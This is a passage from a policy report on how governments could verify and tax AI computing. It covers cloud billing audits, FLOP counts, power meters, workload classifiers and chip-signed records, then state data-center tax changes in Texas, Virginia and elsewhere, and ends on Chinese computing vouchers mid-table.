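Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately it could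 meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would not directly give tax officials what they need. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The bill would also let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits in place of location signals. A chipmaker that developed the software for exports could offer it in US data centers too, but the bill would not require this.

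### Cloud billing and allocation records

Cloud companies already record who rents which machines and for how long, so they can bill customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examined whether regulators could use these records to oversee AI developers, and concluded that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data. Customers can more easily lie about who they are, for example by giving a false name or address.

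Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for auditing these records. The cloud company gathers its allocation logs and bills for each customer, calculates how much computing each one used, and checks that the total matches the hours it billed. It reports the results twice a year. If a developer claimed the research credit on 20 million GPU hours, a tax authority could check that number against the cloud company's report. The records already exist, but such an audit would be new.

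The comparison is useful only if the cloud company is independent of the claimant. A company like Google trains models in its own data centers, so no outside supplier could confirm the hours it claims. The logs also identify the account holder, who may not be the final user. If a developer lets another firm use subsidized machines through its account, the cloud company's bill would not show this.

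These reports would give the tax authority a list of the cloud company's customers and a good estimate of how much each developer spends on computing. They would not include code or training data, which cloud companies normally cannot inspect.

### Counting operations

If a benefit depended on the amount of computing, the government would need a unit to count. The usual one is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Avellar and Grunewald give this formula:

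FLOP = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, the total is

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The next table repeats the calculation at other levels of utilization and adds a hypothetical tax credit of 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP.

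| Utilization | Computing | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $2.3 million |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $3.1 million |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | $3.9 million |

The cloud bill shows 21.6 million chip-hours in all three rows. A developer that reported 50 percent utilization when the true figure was 30 percent would collect two-thirds more money, and the overstatement would not show on the bill. Utilization can vary even more widely, from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent depending on the work, the hardware and the software, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

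The peak speed of many AI chips is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so a law would have to specify which speed to use. Chips contain counters that can help measure utilization, but the owner usually controls the software that reads them.

### Power readings

Metered electricity use is a more independent check, because a utility usually owns the main meter. The example cluster of about 2,200 racks would draw at least 220 megawatts with every rack at full power. If the utility's readings never exceeded 100 megawatts, the owner could not have run them all at full power from the grid. The site might have its own power plant, though, so an inspector would have to look for generators and for cables that bypass the meter.

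A meter reading is precise enough for an electricity tax, but it is much harder to convert into FLOP. Baker and colleagues describe the calculation as

operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per unit of energy(t) dt.

The authority estimates the amount of computing by multiplying the power at each moment by the chips' efficiency at that moment and adding up the results. If it overestimates the efficiency by 20 percent, it overestimates the computing by 20 percent. Efficiency depends on the type of calculation, how often the chip moves data to and from memory, how fast it runs, and its cooling.

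A rise in power use does not necessarily mean that more chips are in use. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) found that, in a cluster at MIT, changes in the number of GPUs assigned to jobs explained only 31 percent of the variation in five-minute power changes. The rest came from changes within jobs already running. The cluster had 448 older V100 chips, so the percentage could be very different at a frontier data center.

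More detailed measurements would help, but they have drawbacks. Baker and colleagues think a few standard meters could cover a whole data center, while precise readings for each chip might require changes to the servers. With detailed readings, the tax authority would also learn more about when and how a company trains its models.

### Why a credit per FLOP would reward waste

Even a perfect count of operations would be a poor basis for a tax credit, because developers can repeat calculations without producing a larger or better model. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes data, and a backward pass, in which the computer uses intermediate results from the forward pass to calculate how to adjust the model. Storing those results takes up memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again.

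Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that a company describes as 10^25 FLOP, although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated many calculations. This repetition does not change the resulting model. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a full training step takes about three times as many as the forward pass alone. Repeating the whole forward pass once therefore adds about a third to the total, and repeating it one and a half times adds about half.

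Some repetition is sensible because it lets a developer train a large model with less memory. A credit per FLOP would pay for all repetition, sensible or not, and for useless work too. Suppose an idle chip could run meaningless arithmetic at 50 percent utilization. In an hour it would perform 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, and its owner would earn 18 cents from the credit in the example. If the chip and its cooling used one kilowatt and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner would make a profit of 10 cents an hour.

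The government could instead count only the operations a model's design requires, which engineers call model FLOP. It would then need technical details of the model and a way to compare the model FLOP with the chip-hours claimed. Baker and colleagues suggest converting model FLOP to chip-hours by dividing it by the number of operations an efficient user would get from one chip in an hour.

For example, a developer might claim 21.6 million chip-hours for a model that required 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the authority assumes 40 percent utilization, the model accounts for only about 16 million of those hours. The developer may have used the other 5 million or so for something else, or it may have used all the hours to train the model at 30 percent utilization. The calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations, so an auditor would have to investigate.

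A credit per chip-hour would avoid paying extra for repeated calculations within the same hour. It would be easy to check against a cloud bill, but it would pay as much for an idle chip as for a busy one.

### Workload classification

Several research teams have tried to identify what a chip is doing from its power use, temperature and memory activity. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang and Chen (2022) released labeled records from the MIT cluster so that researchers could compare methods. The best-known result comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), in which Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers on short samples of GPU readings from this collection, which covers 3,430 jobs. According to Heim and colleagues, the classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy.

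The classifiers were tested under favorable conditions. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The tests also covered few types and sizes of hardware, while a frontier cluster can link tens of thousands of newer chips. A company that stands to gain money may try to mislead the classifier.

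An error rate of 5 percent is also high when most claims are honest. Suppose a company claims a credit for 10,000 jobs, 200 of which don't qualify, and the classifier judges both kinds correctly 95 percent of the time. It would flag 190 of the ineligible jobs, but also 490 eligible ones, so almost three-quarters of the flagged jobs would be eligible. Officials could use the results to decide what to audit, but it would be unfair to reject claims on that basis alone.

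In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier on a more relevant distinction, between training and all other work. It was 98.2 percent accurate across nine GPU models, using readings that Nvidia chips already provide without slowing down. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest kinds of disguised training that were not in the data used to build the classifier. The method also assumes that nobody can forge the readings, but the hardware's owner could do so today.

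Rahman and Tajdari studied developers who disguise training as other work, and they argue that training is hard to hide because the backward pass uses so much energy. A tax credit for training would give companies the opposite incentive, to pass off ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions, as training. A company could add useless calculations until the readings looked like those from training. Using that much energy would be only a modest obstacle if the credit were worth more than the electricity.

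Even a perfect classifier would not settle most research credit claims, because they depend on whether the developer was experimenting. Training a new experimental model and routinely updating an old one can produce the same pattern of power and memory use. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to verify a training run by repeating small parts of it in a data center that both sides trust. They thought this method would take one to five years to develop. It would confirm that the run took place as described, but not that it was research.

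### Records signed by the chip

Future chips could produce usage records that are difficult to forge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps one secret and shares the other with the verifier. A meter inside the chip records its activity, ideally in a protected area that the owner's software cannot change. The chip signs the record with its secret key, and the verifier uses the shared key to confirm that the record came from that chip.

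A tax authority could require a signed record for each chip in a claim, which would make it harder to exaggerate utilization. But if the owner tampers with the utilization meter, the chip will sign a false number. Ansari notes that the counters in current chips exist to help engineers find faults and would offer weak protection against a dishonest owner.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a stronger design that puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor to monitor it. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys. The second processor could also protect trade secrets, for example by certifying that a developer used less than a certain amount of computing on a model, without revealing the exact amount.

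Large training runs use many chips and often build on earlier results, so the records from different chips and runs would also have to be linked. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that each chip record where its data came from, to stop a developer from leaving earlier work out of the total. These logs would need little storage, about 30 megabytes for a million separate sources.

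Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms began now, a tax authority could not rely on the meters' records until sometime between 2032 and 2034. By then, many owners will have replaced the chips they are buying today, possibly more than once.

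### Which checks are ready for tax

The table compares the methods as a tax authority might use them.

| Question | Method | Readiness and cost | What a claimant could falsify | What the authority would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the chips exist? | Serial numbers and site visits | Ready; takes a lot of labor | Labels and whole servers, if inspectors don't test them | Number, type and arrangement of chips |
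| Are they in the right place? | Site visits; signal delay | Visits ready; signal delay has prototypes and might cost up to $12.5 million a year for servers | Location, if it steals a chip's key | Approximate location between visits |
| Who uses them? | Cloud billing and allocation logs | Records exist; audits would be new | Customer's identity, or the logs if it runs the cloud itself | Customers and hours |
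| How much computing did they do? | Power meters and the FLOP formula | Site meters ready; FLOP counts depend on uncertain estimates | Utilization; power from unmetered generators | Power use and scale of computing |
| Was it the qualifying kind? | Workload classification | Works in tests; not reliable enough to reject claims | Chip readings or patterns of activity | Type of activity, without code or data |
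| How much computing, with proof of origin? | Records signed by the chip | Several years away | The meter, if it defeats the protection | Signed totals for each chip |

To make a benefit verifiable today, a government would tie it to working chips at a particular site, and could use power readings to confirm that the site was active. If the claimant rented machines from an independent cloud company, the government could also check that company's records. A benefit for frontier research would also require human judgment, because officials would have to examine project records and ask what each large job was for.

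The engineers who ran the computing jobs usually know how the hardware was used. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, since neither needs new technology. The value of both depends on how many employees know about a false claim and whether any of them will report it.

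## Redesigned programs: caps, repayment rules, size limits and electricity taxes

Several states cut back their data center tax breaks in 2026, and Virginia began to tax the electricity that data centers use. Officials can apply most of the new rules with a calendar, a purchase record or an electric meter, which avoids the hardest problems of measuring computing. The rules treat AI and ordinary data centers alike. Most are less than a year old, and nobody yet knows how much they have changed where companies build.

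| Change | Where | Leak it reduces | Problem it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on new exemptions | Ohio, Illinois, Arizona, Massachusetts | Benefits to new projects that would have come anyway | Old agreements continue to cost money |
| Repeal | Proposed in Texas | The same, and possibly at existing sites too | Companies trust later promises less |
| No relief for replacement servers | Washington | Tax-free purchases at sites that already exist | Owners describe replacements as expansion |
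| Time limit | Texas, Iowa | Open-ended cost | Owners buy early, before the limit |
| Minimum size | Florida | Benefits to small, ordinary data centers | Favors the largest companies |
| Repayment rule | Texas, Virginia | Benefits to companies that break their commitments | Has little force without audits |
| Performance bond | Georgia | Failure to repay | Costs young companies more |
| Electricity tax | Virginia | None directly; recovers some revenue | Also falls on companies that never used the exemption |

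### Pauses and repeals

On May 27, 2026, Governor DeWine, who had vetoed a repeal of Ohio's exemption, announced a pause. The state's Tax Credit Authority was to stop considering new applications after its meeting that month, according to the law firm Venable's review, *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). In Illinois, Governor Pritzker ordered officials to stop processing new agreements from July 1. Arizona's budget talks reportedly included a three-year moratorium on new exemption certificates, and Walczak's June table already listed the exemption as paused.

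Leddy (2026), in *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*, adds that Massachusetts is holding off on applications and that Maine has ended some benefits for data centers that open on or after August 1, 2026. Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025.

A pause stops a state from subsidizing new projects that would have come anyway, but it also turns away projects that depended on the exemption. It doesn't affect agreements already signed. Ohio has such agreements with 18 companies, some for up to 40 years, so the state's losses can keep growing even if no other company joins the program.

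Texas may go further and repeal its sales tax exemption for data centers. Lawmakers filed at least five repeal bills on November 9, the first day of filing for the 2027 session, according to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. By that evening, 23 of the Senate's 31 members and members-elect had signed Senate Bill 293. Joan Huffman, the Republican finance chair who wrote the bill, argues that a good project "should make sense without a multi-billion-dollar subsidy", as Fox 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation* reports. The governor asked for repeal in June. But the session does not open until January 12, and different parties will control the two chambers, so the exemption remains in force for now.

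The bills differ on the 138 data centers that already have certificates. House Bill 167 would let them keep the exemption until their terms run out, while Huffman says hers would end it for everyone on the day the law takes effect. Both would reject applications still pending on that day.

An owner that has already built in Texas has few alternatives when it needs new servers, so HB 167 would protect the purchases that probably need a subsidy least. It would also reward companies that obtain a certificate before the deadline, even for projects they would build without one. Texas certified 59 of the 138 between January and late July 2026, but the construction boom alone could explain that number, without a rush to beat a repeal.

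A separate Texas bill, Senate Bill 36, would reportedly bar data centers from seeking several kinds of local abatements and rebates, and stop local governments from renewing those already granted. If it passed and the sales tax exemption were not repealed, a company could still buy its racks free of sales tax but could not stack those local benefits on top.

### Replacement servers and time limits

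Washington State kept its exemption for a new data center's original servers but ended it for their replacements on July 1, 2026. The example cluster contains $6.7 billion of racks, and an owner that replaces them every three years buys five sets in fifteen years. At a 6 percent tax rate, exempting all five sets would cost the state about $2 billion, while exempting only the original racks would cost $402 million. If the owner replaced its racks every six years, the full exemption would cost $1.2 billion over the same period.

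The state probably loses little investment, because few owners would abandon a building and a power connection to avoid tax on their next servers, though they might keep their old chips somewhat longer.

The new boundary gives owners a reason to describe replacements as expansion. For example, a company could put new racks in an additional hall and shut down the old ones a few months later. An auditor could compare the site's power capacity before and after, since a real expansion normally needs more power. But a replacement can also need more power, because newer chips can draw more electricity than the ones they replace. Washington also stopped exempting data centers that qualify by refurbishing an existing building. That removes another subsidy for sites already in use, although it may lead some companies to build on new land when they could have reused an old building.

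Time limits are much looser. Texas's basic exemption can last fifteen years, long enough to cover all five sets of racks in the example. Iowa has also adopted time limits. As an exemption nears its end, an owner can save tax by ordering its next servers a year early, which costs the state revenue without adding lasting capacity. Legislatures can also extend the dates. Virginia's exemption generally ends in 2035, but according to Venable, companies that invest and hire enough can keep it until 2040 or 2050.

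### Florida's 100-megawatt minimum

Florida set a minimum size for eligible data centers, the opposite approach to states worried about very large ones. The minimum excludes small server halls that a state might subsidize by accident, and it comes closer than most rules to selecting frontier AI hardware. But it still admits a 100-megawatt cloud data center that runs no AI, and it excludes a 20-megawatt AI cluster at a university or young company.

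Only the largest companies and their suppliers can easily meet Texas's $200 million minimum. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site costs $3.8 billion, nineteen times that amount. These companies also have the easiest access to capital, so some probably need the exemption least.

Owners of projects just below the minimum size have a strong reason to expand. A 90-megawatt site would cost about $3.4 billion, including $2.3 billion of racks, on which the owner would owe about $137 million in tax at 6 percent. Adding 10 megawatts would cost $380 million but eliminate that tax, a saving that would cover 36 percent of the expansion's cost. The state would then forgo tax on all 100 megawatts to gain the last 10. Exempting only the load above a certain size would avoid this jump.

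New York's limit creates the reverse incentive. In July 2026 the state imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, which gives developers there a reason to keep their projects just below that size.

### Repayment rules and bonds

Texas requires a data center that misses its commitments to repay the tax it avoided. Companies certify their own eligibility at first, and the state may not check it for years. Of the 20 projects that had entered the audit process by July 2026, six had failed or withdrawn, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Texas lawmakers question billions in tax breaks for data centers* (2026). It is unclear how auditors chose the 20. Even if the choice was random, the true rate of failure or withdrawal among such projects could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent.

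The job requirement appears to be the main obstacle. Brad Reynolds, the comptroller's chief revenue estimator, told senators that some data centers have trouble reaching 20 jobs. This is a little surprising, because paying 20 people $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year, while the exemption saves $62.5 million on every $1 billion of equipment. The investment requirement is far easier to meet. Nine projects required to invest a combined $2.7 billion invested more than $9.1 billion, Reynolds said in Texas Public Radio's *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* (2026).

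Texas ordered one company to repay nearly $5.6 million after the company voluntarily gave up its certificate. That is the tax on about $90 million of purchases at the state's 6.25 percent rate. Texas can therefore recover money, but this amount is small next to an annual cost of more than $1 billion.

Late repayment can leave a company better off than if it had never claimed the tax break. Suppose it saves $50 million in tax and returns the same amount five years later. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that repayment is worth $34 million today, so the company has in effect gained $16 million from an interest-free loan. Charging interest at a market rate would remove the gain. So would collecting the tax first and refunding it once the company qualifies, as Minnesota does.

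A repayment rule also recovers little if the company that signed the agreement has no assets left. This can happen when a developer sets up a separate subsidiary for each project. Georgia combines investment deadlines with performance bonds, under which an insurer or bank promises to pay if the company does not. The state can then collect from the insurer or bank, but only up to the bond's value. A $20 million bond would cover about 3 percent of the $600 million saved on $10 billion of chips. Insurers charge more to cover companies with weak credit, so a large bond would burden a young cloud company more than Google or Microsoft.

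None of these tools recovers money from a company that keeps its promises on a project it had already decided to build. To recover that money, a state would have to write evidence about that decision into the agreement. For instance, a company could certify that it had not yet bought land or ordered transformers, and agree to repay everything if records later showed otherwise.

### Virginia's electricity tax

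Virginia's Senate wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers in January 2027, more than eight years early, while the House wanted to keep it. Their compromise, which passed on June 22, 2026, keeps the exemption but taxes the electricity they use. Uptime Institute sees this as a way for governments to preserve incentives for new investment while collecting more from existing facilities.

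The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a tax of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2028. The tax covers both utility power and power a company generates for itself, with no exception for wind or solar, so a data center cannot avoid it by building its own plant. The general fund can keep at most $600 million a year. After administrative costs, the state returns anything above that to the operators in proportion to the tax each paid.

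A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year:

100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.011 ≈ $9.6 million.

If a data center's electricity otherwise costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax raises its power bill by about 14 percent. But power is a small expense next to AI chips. The example cluster of 2,200 racks would draw about 220 megawatts at full power, and its owner would owe about $21 million a year in electricity tax. At a 6 percent rate, the sales tax exemption saves the owner $402 million on the racks, which equals 19 years of electricity tax.

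The exemption is worth most to companies that buy expensive chips and replace them often. The electricity tax depends only on power, so it is higher relative to the equipment's value for old, inefficient servers. Together, the two policies encourage owners to replace those servers with new ones, which they can buy tax-free.

Companies whose data centers meet the law's one-megawatt threshold owe the electricity tax even if they pay sales tax on their equipment. The tax is therefore a poor way to recover a subsidy from the companies that received it. Lowering the exemption rate would do that more directly.

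#### Who pays and who measures

If several companies use one data center, the company responsible for the utility account owes the tax. In a colocation building, that will often be the landlord, who can pass the cost on to tenants if the leases allow it. Any refund goes to the same account in a later fiscal year, without interest. A tenant that paid the tax through higher rent might have left by then and would get its share back only if the landlord passed it on, which gives landlords a new way to keep money that tenants paid.

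The utility's bill is a good example of third-party reporting because the utility already meters the electricity, adds the tax as a separate line, and gains nothing by understating it. Power that a company generates on-site is harder to check. The operator reports its own usage every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which verifies it with the State Corporation Commission, the body that regulates utilities and collects the tax.

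An electricity meter cannot distinguish AI training from web hosting, and the law does not require this distinction. It excludes facilities whose primary function is to provide internet access or communication services. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) infers from this that AI data centers are the main target, but the definition also covers ordinary cloud storage and corporate servers. An operator with both telecommunications and cloud equipment in a building could try to qualify for the exclusion by presenting telecommunications as the building's primary function.

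#### The cap and the incentive to save power

At $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, the state reaches its $600 million limit when data centers use

$600 million / $0.011 ≈ 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year,

which is a constant load of about 6.2 gigawatts. Virginia's data centers used about 5.05 gigawatts in 2024, according to News From The States, which cites a JLARC figure based on forecasts of peak load. Even if they had drawn that much all year, the tax would have raised only about $487 million.

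Collections so far do not show whether the cap will bind this year. The tax raised $91.4 million in the first four months of the fiscal year, including $66.5 million in October (Schmidt, 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*). If every later month matched October, the total would be about $623 million. But raising $66.5 million from one month's electricity use would require a constant load of more than 8 gigawatts, so October's payments probably covered earlier months too. If the $91.4 million is the tax on all electricity used from July through September, revenue is running at only about $366 million a year, below the state's forecast of $600 million.

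Above the cap, the refund lowers the effective tax rate. Let K be the $600 million, T the total electricity that data centers use and x the amount one operator uses. Ignoring administrative costs, the operator pays

0.011x − (0.011T − K) × x/T = Kx/T.

The first term is the tax it pays during the year, and the second is its refund. If total use rises to 65 billion kilowatt-hours, the tax brings in $715 million and the state returns $115 million. The 100-megawatt site gets back about $1.5 million of the $9.6 million it paid, so its effective rate falls from 1.1 cents to about 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

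An operator that saves power still pays less, but part of its saving comes at the expense of other operators, because its lower use reduces the total and so the refund on each kilowatt-hour. A company with many data centers bears more of that loss itself. The table shows how much tax operators save in a year by cutting their use by a constant 10 megawatts.

| Who saves 10 megawatts | Tax saved below the cap | Tax saved at 65 billion kilowatt-hours |
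|---|---|---|
| Operator of one 100-megawatt site | $964,000 | $799,000 |
| Operator with 20 percent of all use | $964,000 | $648,000 |
| All operators together | $964,000 | $0 |

The last row is zero because the operators together owe $600 million however much they use, as long as the total stays above the cap. If one company uses less power, the others pay more of the tax. This weakens the tax as a conservation measure, though not by much for any single operator. The electricity itself would cost about $7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives companies a much stronger reason to save power than the tax does.

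The cap also limits the state's incentive to favor new data centers. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the revenue could give Virginia a stake in seeing more of them built. That is true until the revenue reaches $600 million a year, after which another data center adds nothing to the general fund through this tax.

Virginia has thus capped what it collects from data centers without capping the revenue it gives up through the exemption. Operators reported saving $1.941 billion through the exemption in fiscal 2025, 50 percent more than the year before. Collecting the full $600 million would offset 31 percent of that amount. If the exemption's cost grew by another 50 percent, $600 million would offset only 21 percent.

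#### A new estimate from Virginia's auditor

The case for the exemption looks weaker than it did when lawmakers made the compromise. In November 2026, JLARC cut its estimate of the but-for share from 90–100 percent to about 50 percent, based on a statistical analysis of exemptions across the country. Its review also found that the exemption generated 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar of tax forgone, Heckt reports in the news story *JLARC*. At a share of 50 percent, the state could have collected only half of each forgone dollar without the exemption, so its net loss is closer to 28 cents than 78.

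A share of 50 percent falls between the break-even levels for Virginia's localities and its state government. At that share, the state's investment figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025 imply that localities gain about $1.4 billion over five years and the state loses about $0.3 billion. The new electricity tax makes some sense because it raises money for the state, while repeal would put the localities' property tax revenue at risk.

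Kentucky similarly exempts data center equipment but charges 6 percent sales tax on electricity, and most counties add 3 percent for schools. On electricity priced at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the two taxes add about 0.7 cents, compared with 1.1 cents in Virginia. Kentucky's school tax has no $600 million limit, and local residents get the revenue. Texas, by contrast, exempts a qualifying data center's electricity as well as its servers.

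### Taxes on revenue, computing and tokens

Electricity is easy to tax because it is already metered, but it is a poor measure of what a data center earns or produces. Two senators have proposed taxing revenue instead. Ruben Gallego suggests a 10 percent federal tax on a data center's gross revenue, and Ron Wyden's draft leaves the rate undecided but would set a higher one for data centers that the largest cloud companies use, according to Mayer Brown.

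A revenue tax could be much larger than Virginia's tax. Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate implies that a 100-megawatt AI data center would earn back its $3.8 billion cost in a year. A 10 percent tax on that revenue would be $380 million, forty times the Virginia tax. The estimate uses on-demand prices, and many customers pay less, but even with a quarter of the revenue, the tax would be about ten times Virginia's.

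It would also be harder to apply. A cloud company that rents machines to an outside developer has invoices showing its revenue, but a company that trains models in its own data centers sells nothing at that stage, so officials would have to estimate what the computing was worth. Otherwise, the tax would favor developers that own their data centers over those that rent. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the parts of Wyden's draft that remove existing tax benefits would be easier to enact than the new tax. It cites an estimate that Senator Warner's narrower plan, which would end immediate deductions for AI data centers, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

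A tax on computing would apply directly to training. A tax per FLOP would reward developers for avoiding needless calculations, whereas a credit per FLOP rewards them for running more. But developers would also save money by underreporting how many calculations their chips performed, which a cloud bill would not show. A tax on chip-hours would be easier to check against that bill, but an hour on an old chip would be taxed the same as an hour on one several times faster, which would again favor companies with the newest hardware.

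Companies that sell access to models already count tokens for billing, so a tax on the tokens a model produces would not require a new way of measuring. But companies divide text into tokens differently, and the same paragraph can be 100 tokens in one model and 130 in another. A developer could reduce its tax by making each token cover more text. Developers also charge for tokens a model generates while working through a problem, which customers may never see, so the law would have to specify whether the tax applies to them.

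A fixed tax per token would quickly become a larger share of the price as prices fell. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would be 5 percent of a $2 price. If the price fell 60 percent, about the drop Nvidia's Kress reported for the six months to November 2026, it would be 80 cents, and the tax would be 12.5 percent of that. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this, but it would collect nothing from users of free services.

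Training produces no output for sale, so a token tax would reach it only later, if customers used the finished model. If a company ran an open model on its own machines, there would be no seller to count its tokens. One advantage over Virginia's tax is that a state could charge a token tax based on where the customer lives, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data center to another state.

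| Tax base | Who already measures it | What it misses | How companies could lower the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utility | Value and purpose of the computing | Use efficient chips or move elsewhere |
| Revenue | Buyer and seller | Computing that a company uses itself | Set low prices between affiliates |
| FLOP or chip-hours | Cloud company for hours; nobody reliably for FLOP | Whether the work had value | Understate utilization or buy faster chips |
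| Output tokens | Company that sells the model | Training and private use of open models | Make each token longer |

Texas already has something close to a token tax based on price. Its comptroller's office has long interpreted a 1987 sales tax on data processing to include cloud computing and AI services. On November 18, 2026, Comptroller Don Huffines proposed to exclude both, according to National Law Review's *Texas Comptroller Moves to End Sales Tax on Streaming* (2026). If his rule and a repeal of the data center exemption both took effect, Texas would tax the servers but not the services. Walczak's argument supports the opposite policy of exempting business equipment and taxing what consumers buy.

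### Industry's objections and the evidence on relocation

The industry's best argument is that companies have already put money into buildings and electrical systems, which outlast several sets of racks and cannot move to another state. If Texas ended existing exemptions, the owner of the example cluster would owe about $419 million in tax on its next $6.7 billion of racks. It may have chosen the site on the understanding that it would owe none for fifteen or twenty years. The contract between landlord and tenant determines which of them pays, but contracts signed before anyone expected a repeal may not cover this.

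Texas has historically treated such incentives as commitments, according to Mondaq's *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (2026), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm has an interest in that view because it has set up a trade association for Texas data centers, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Companies that expect a state to withdraw an exemption early will give it less weight when they choose a site.

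Suppose a company buys equal sets of racks now, in five years and in ten. At a discount rate of 8 percent, an exemption on all three is worth 2.14 times the tax on one set. If the company thinks repeal before the second purchase is as likely as not, the exemption's value to it falls by 27 percent, to 1.57 times the tax on one set. The state would still forgo the full amount if it kept its promise. Exempting only the initial purchase avoids most of this problem, because there is little left to repeal once the servers are in place.

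Trade groups make the broader claim that the changes will drive investment away. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January* reports an industry warning that early repeal could halt investment in the state. The Data Center Coalition, which represents large technology companies, said the electricity tax could also weaken Virginia's position, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (2026) quotes Dan Diorio, a vice president of the coalition, as saying that repeal in Texas would send a "hostile message" to companies thinking about the long term.

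The coalition also commissioned a study that found data centers paid $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes in Texas in 2024. That is a useful measure of what the state could have lost if they had all stayed away, but it includes taxes from data centers that would have come without the exemption.

There is little evidence so far that projects have moved. Mark Sommer, a tax lawyer in Kentucky, told Leddy that dozens of data centers are coming to the state. He credited its power supply, highways and airports, and did not say that any of the projects had left a state with a pause. Ellen Miller of JLARC told Virginia legislators that power, other infrastructure and community acceptance now influence location more than the exemption does. If she is right, the pauses may drive away fewer projects than the industry fears.

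This will be difficult to test in Texas, where a repeal would affect the most construction. In August, the governor paused approvals for data centers to connect to the state's main grid until officials finish an audit, which they expect to do in December. A month later, he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects until then. Any fall in new projects could come from those orders, from the proposed repeal or from companies waiting to see which bill passes.

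## Grants, vouchers and public computing time

A government can pay for computing directly instead of giving up an open-ended amount of tax. It can contribute to the cost of chips, reimburse part of a cloud bill, or allocate hours on a machine it has bought or booked. This support normally has a budget and named recipients, so its cost is easier to control, but officials have to decide who gets it.

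### City vouchers in China

Chinese cities use vouchers to pay part of a company's bill for rented AI computing. The Financial Times counted at least 17 cities that had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, according to PYMNTS's *China Offers ‘Computing Vouchers’ to Small AI Startups*. Some cities now offer much more.

The best-known program, run by the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (北京经济技术开发区), spends 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year. Qian and colleagues mistakenly attribute it to Beijing's municipal government. According to the zone's guide for early 2026, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*, the program covers 30 percent of the cost of renting GPUs, up to 20 million yuan a year per company. A company would reach that limit by renting about 67 million yuan of GPU time, and five such companies would use up the budget. Storage, networking and security services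 do not qualify, so a cloud company that sells them together with GPUs has a reason to charge more for the GPUs and less for the other services.

The city government runs a separate voucher with four tracks, which 北京市经济和信息化局 describes in *算力券政策申报说明*. The last column shows the contract size at which a recipient reaches the maximum.

| Track | Share of rental paid | Maximum | Contract that reaches it |
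|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutes working on topics such as AI agents | 50% | 30 million yuan | 60 million yuan |
| Projects on national or city priority lists | 20% | 5 million yuan | 25 million yuan |
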